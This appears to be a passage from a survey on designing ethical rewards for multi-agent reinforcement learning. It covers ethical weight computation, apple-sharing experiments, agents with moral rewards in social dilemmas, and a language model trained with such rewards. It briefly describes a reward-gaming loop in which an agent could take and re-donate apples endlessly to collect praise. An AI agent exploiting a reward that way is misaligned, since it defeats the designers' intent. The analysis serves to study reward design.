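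A potential acts like a set of initial values in the Q-table, which a single agent in a fixed MDP eventually unlearns. In a game, these values change how each agent acts early on, which changes what the others learn. Their effect can therefore last, and the theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents will reach.

### An ethical weight for every agent

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, extend the theorem on sufficient ethical weights to games. They want ethical behaviour to be dominant, meaning that it is each agent's best policy whatever the others do. This is a stronger requirement than a Nash equilibrium. An agent with a dominant policy doesn't need to predict the others, so it can learn by itself.

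Their theorem assumes that each agent has a policy that is best on both norms and praise, no matter what the other agents do. This policy must also be the best of the ethical policies for the agent's own task. Then some finite weight makes the ethical joint policy dominant in the combined game. As in the single-agent case, the proof relies on the number of deterministic policies being finite.

The method for computing the weight splits the game into single-agent problems twice:

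1. Choose any joint policy, such as everybody standing still. For each agent in turn, hold the others to it and compute the policy that puts ethics first and the agent's task second. Together, these policies form the reference joint policy.
2. For each agent in turn, hold the others to the reference policy and compute the ethical weight with the single-agent algorithm. The largest of these weights is the weight for everybody.

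The first step can start anywhere because a dominant policy does not depend on what the other agents do. The second step also requires that the ethical joint policy be dominant whenever it is a Nash equilibrium. This holds if an agent needs the most incentive to behave ethically when all the others already do. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues have in mind cases such as saving a drowning child, where one rescuer is enough.

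The prisoner's dilemma above meets this condition, because an agent needs a weight of 2/3 to prefer cooperating with a cooperator and 1/4 to prefer cooperating with a defector. The stag hunt fails the condition. Suppose the ethical reward is 1 for cooperating. An agent with a cooperative partner already prefers to cooperate, so any positive weight would pass the second step. With a partner that defects, cooperating earns 1 + w and defecting earns 2, so the weight has to exceed 1. At a weight of 0.1, mutual defection is still an equilibrium and the agents may learn it. By the theorem, a sufficient weight exists, but the method would not find it.

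### Sharing apples

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the method on a game in which two agents gather apples on a small grid. Each needs ten apples to survive. When both reach for the same apple, the more efficient agent always gets it. Either agent can put apples into a shared donation box or take them out.

The individual reward is 1 for each apple gathered, −1 for each apple donated, and −1 for each step with fewer than ten apples. The ethical reward is 0.7 for donating a surplus apple while the box has room, and −1 for taking from the box when the agent already has enough. If the ethical reward has weight w, a donation has an immediate combined reward of 0.7w − 1, which is positive only when w is above 1.43. The computed weights are higher because the agents also consider later rewards. When the box could hold five apples, the less efficient agent needed a weight of 2.6 and the other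 needed 1.6, so both got 2.6.

Each agent then trained independently with Q-learning for 60,000 episodes. The table gives the average number of apples at the end of 50 test runs.

| Room in the box | Ethical weight | Less efficient agent | More efficient agent | Left in the box | Both survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical reward | – | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% |
| 1 apple | 2.2 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% |
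| 5 apples | 2.6 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% |
| 15 apples | 1.9 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% |

The ethical reward saved the weaker agent in every run. Bigger donation boxes also reduced inequality, although the weaker agent had fewer apples with the largest box than with the smallest. About a third of all the apples lay unused in the largest box at the end. The agents received praise for donating whether or not anybody needed the apples.

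Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue informally that the game meets their assumptions and note that testing for dominant equilibria in Markov games is an open problem. Strictly, the game breaks one of the assumptions. An agent with ten apples can take one from a full box, donate it again, and repeat this forever. This earns more praise than any policy that respects the norm, so no policy both respects the norm and earns the most praise. The robot that endangered people to rescue them had the same problem. In this game the agent has no incentive to repeat the loop, because it loses 1 in penalties each round and gains at most 0.7 in praise.

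### What a deep-learning version gives up

The exact method needs a small, fully observable game with known transition probabilities. In *Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) replace both steps with neural-network training. They obtain the reference policy from a multi-agent version of PPO that puts ethics before the task. They then search for the weight by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. To test a weight, they train the agents with it and check whether the agents' total ethical return is close enough to the reference policy's. If it is, they try a smaller weight, and otherwise a larger one.

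This version assumes without proof that a sufficient weight exists. Nothing guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium, or that the result is dominant. Each test also covers only one training result, although a game may have several equilibria at the same weight.

The experiments used a bigger apple game with five agents, partial views of the grid and a survival threshold of 40 apples. Efficient agents succeeded in 85% of their attempts to pick up an apple, and the others in 15%. After the search, the agents trained again from scratch, each with its own network.

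| Efficient agents | Ethical weight | All survived, no ethical reward | All survived, with ethical reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.5 | 10% | 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 1.72 | 66% | 98% |

Designing each version took seven training runs and, according to the paper, 420 million steps. A weight of 5 gave slightly more ethical behaviour but lowered individual returns, so Mayoral-Macau and colleagues look for the smallest weight that works.

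The test adds up the ethical returns of all the agents and accepts a total within 4 of the reference, so it can miss one agent's failure to act ethically. In the version with four efficient agents, the fifth agent's ethical return under the reference policy was only 0.83, too small for the test to detect whether that agent behaved ethically. After the final training, that agent's ethical return was 0, and its individual return had fallen from −7.9 to −18.1. The total ethical return was still slightly above the reference, and all the agents survived in 98% of episodes.

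### Learners with different moralities

A designer can rarely choose the rewards of every agent that a system will meet. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, paired Q-learning agents that had different rewards, each based loosely on a moral theory:

| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | its own payoff |
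| Utilitarian | the sum of both payoffs |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the other cooperated last time, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 minus the difference between the payoffs divided by their sum |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |

A sixth agent mixed equality and kindness. The moral rewards replaced the game payoff instead of being added to it, although the utilitarian reward is equivalent to adding an ethical term with a weight of 1. Each pair of agents played 10,000 rounds of a game, remembering only the previous round, and Tennant and colleagues repeated this 100 times.

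In the prisoner's dilemma (with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1), the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents always ended up cooperating with one another. They also cooperated with the selfish agent, which exploited them in every run. The utilitarian agent's reward explains its cooperation, since cooperating always adds 1 to the sum of the two payoffs. The deontological agent's reward does not, because after the other agent defects, cooperating and defecting earn the same reward, and the agent's behaviour depends on how it breaks ties.

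Equality agents defected against each other in half the runs. Mutual defection is as equal as mutual cooperation, so both outcomes earn the full reward of 1. With longer training, the agents slowly learned to cooperate.

The selfish agent's results also show that learning can fail to reach equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the best response to an agent that always cooperates is to cooperate, which earns 5 instead of 4. Yet the selfish agent ended up defecting against cooperative partners in up to 43% of runs, which lowered both agents' payoffs.

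### Language models trained with moral rewards

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied similar rewards to Gemma2-2b, a language model with about two billion parameters. The model read a description of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and chose each move by replying with one of two neutral labels. It trained with PPO for 1,000 episodes, either against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move, or against a second copy of the model that was also learning. Each setting had five runs.

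The model learned to defect against tit-for-tat when its reward was the game payoff. Defecting is a best response only for an agent that largely ignores later rounds, although Tennant and colleagues describe this outcome as an equilibrium. Cooperating with tit-for-tat earns 3 in every round, while defecting earns 4 once and then 1 in each later round, so cooperating is better for any discount factor above 1/3.

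With a penalty of 3 for defecting against a player that had just cooperated, the model almost never did so. With the sum of the players' payoffs as its reward, it learned mutual cooperation. When the penalty was added to the game payoff, the model both cooperated and defected, but still followed the norm against defecting on a player that had just cooperated. Results were similar when two models learned at once, with slightly more defection under the summed payoffs and the combined payoff and penalty. Models first trained on the game payoff partly unlearned their selfish strategy when the reward switched to a moral one halfway through training.

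Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games, with new labels for the moves. The model trained on the norm followed it almost perfectly. The utilitarian model cooperated in every game, including one in which defecting would have produced a larger total payoff. It had learned to cooperate, which maximises the total payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, rather than to maximise the total payoff in whichever game it was playing.

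Another approach changes how the agents learn and leaves their rewards alone. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models learn greedy behavior in social dilemmas when each is trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on its own objective. With AdAlign, a training method that takes the other agent's learning into account, the models learned the optimal strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The game's equilibria are the same under both methods, but the agents learn different ones.
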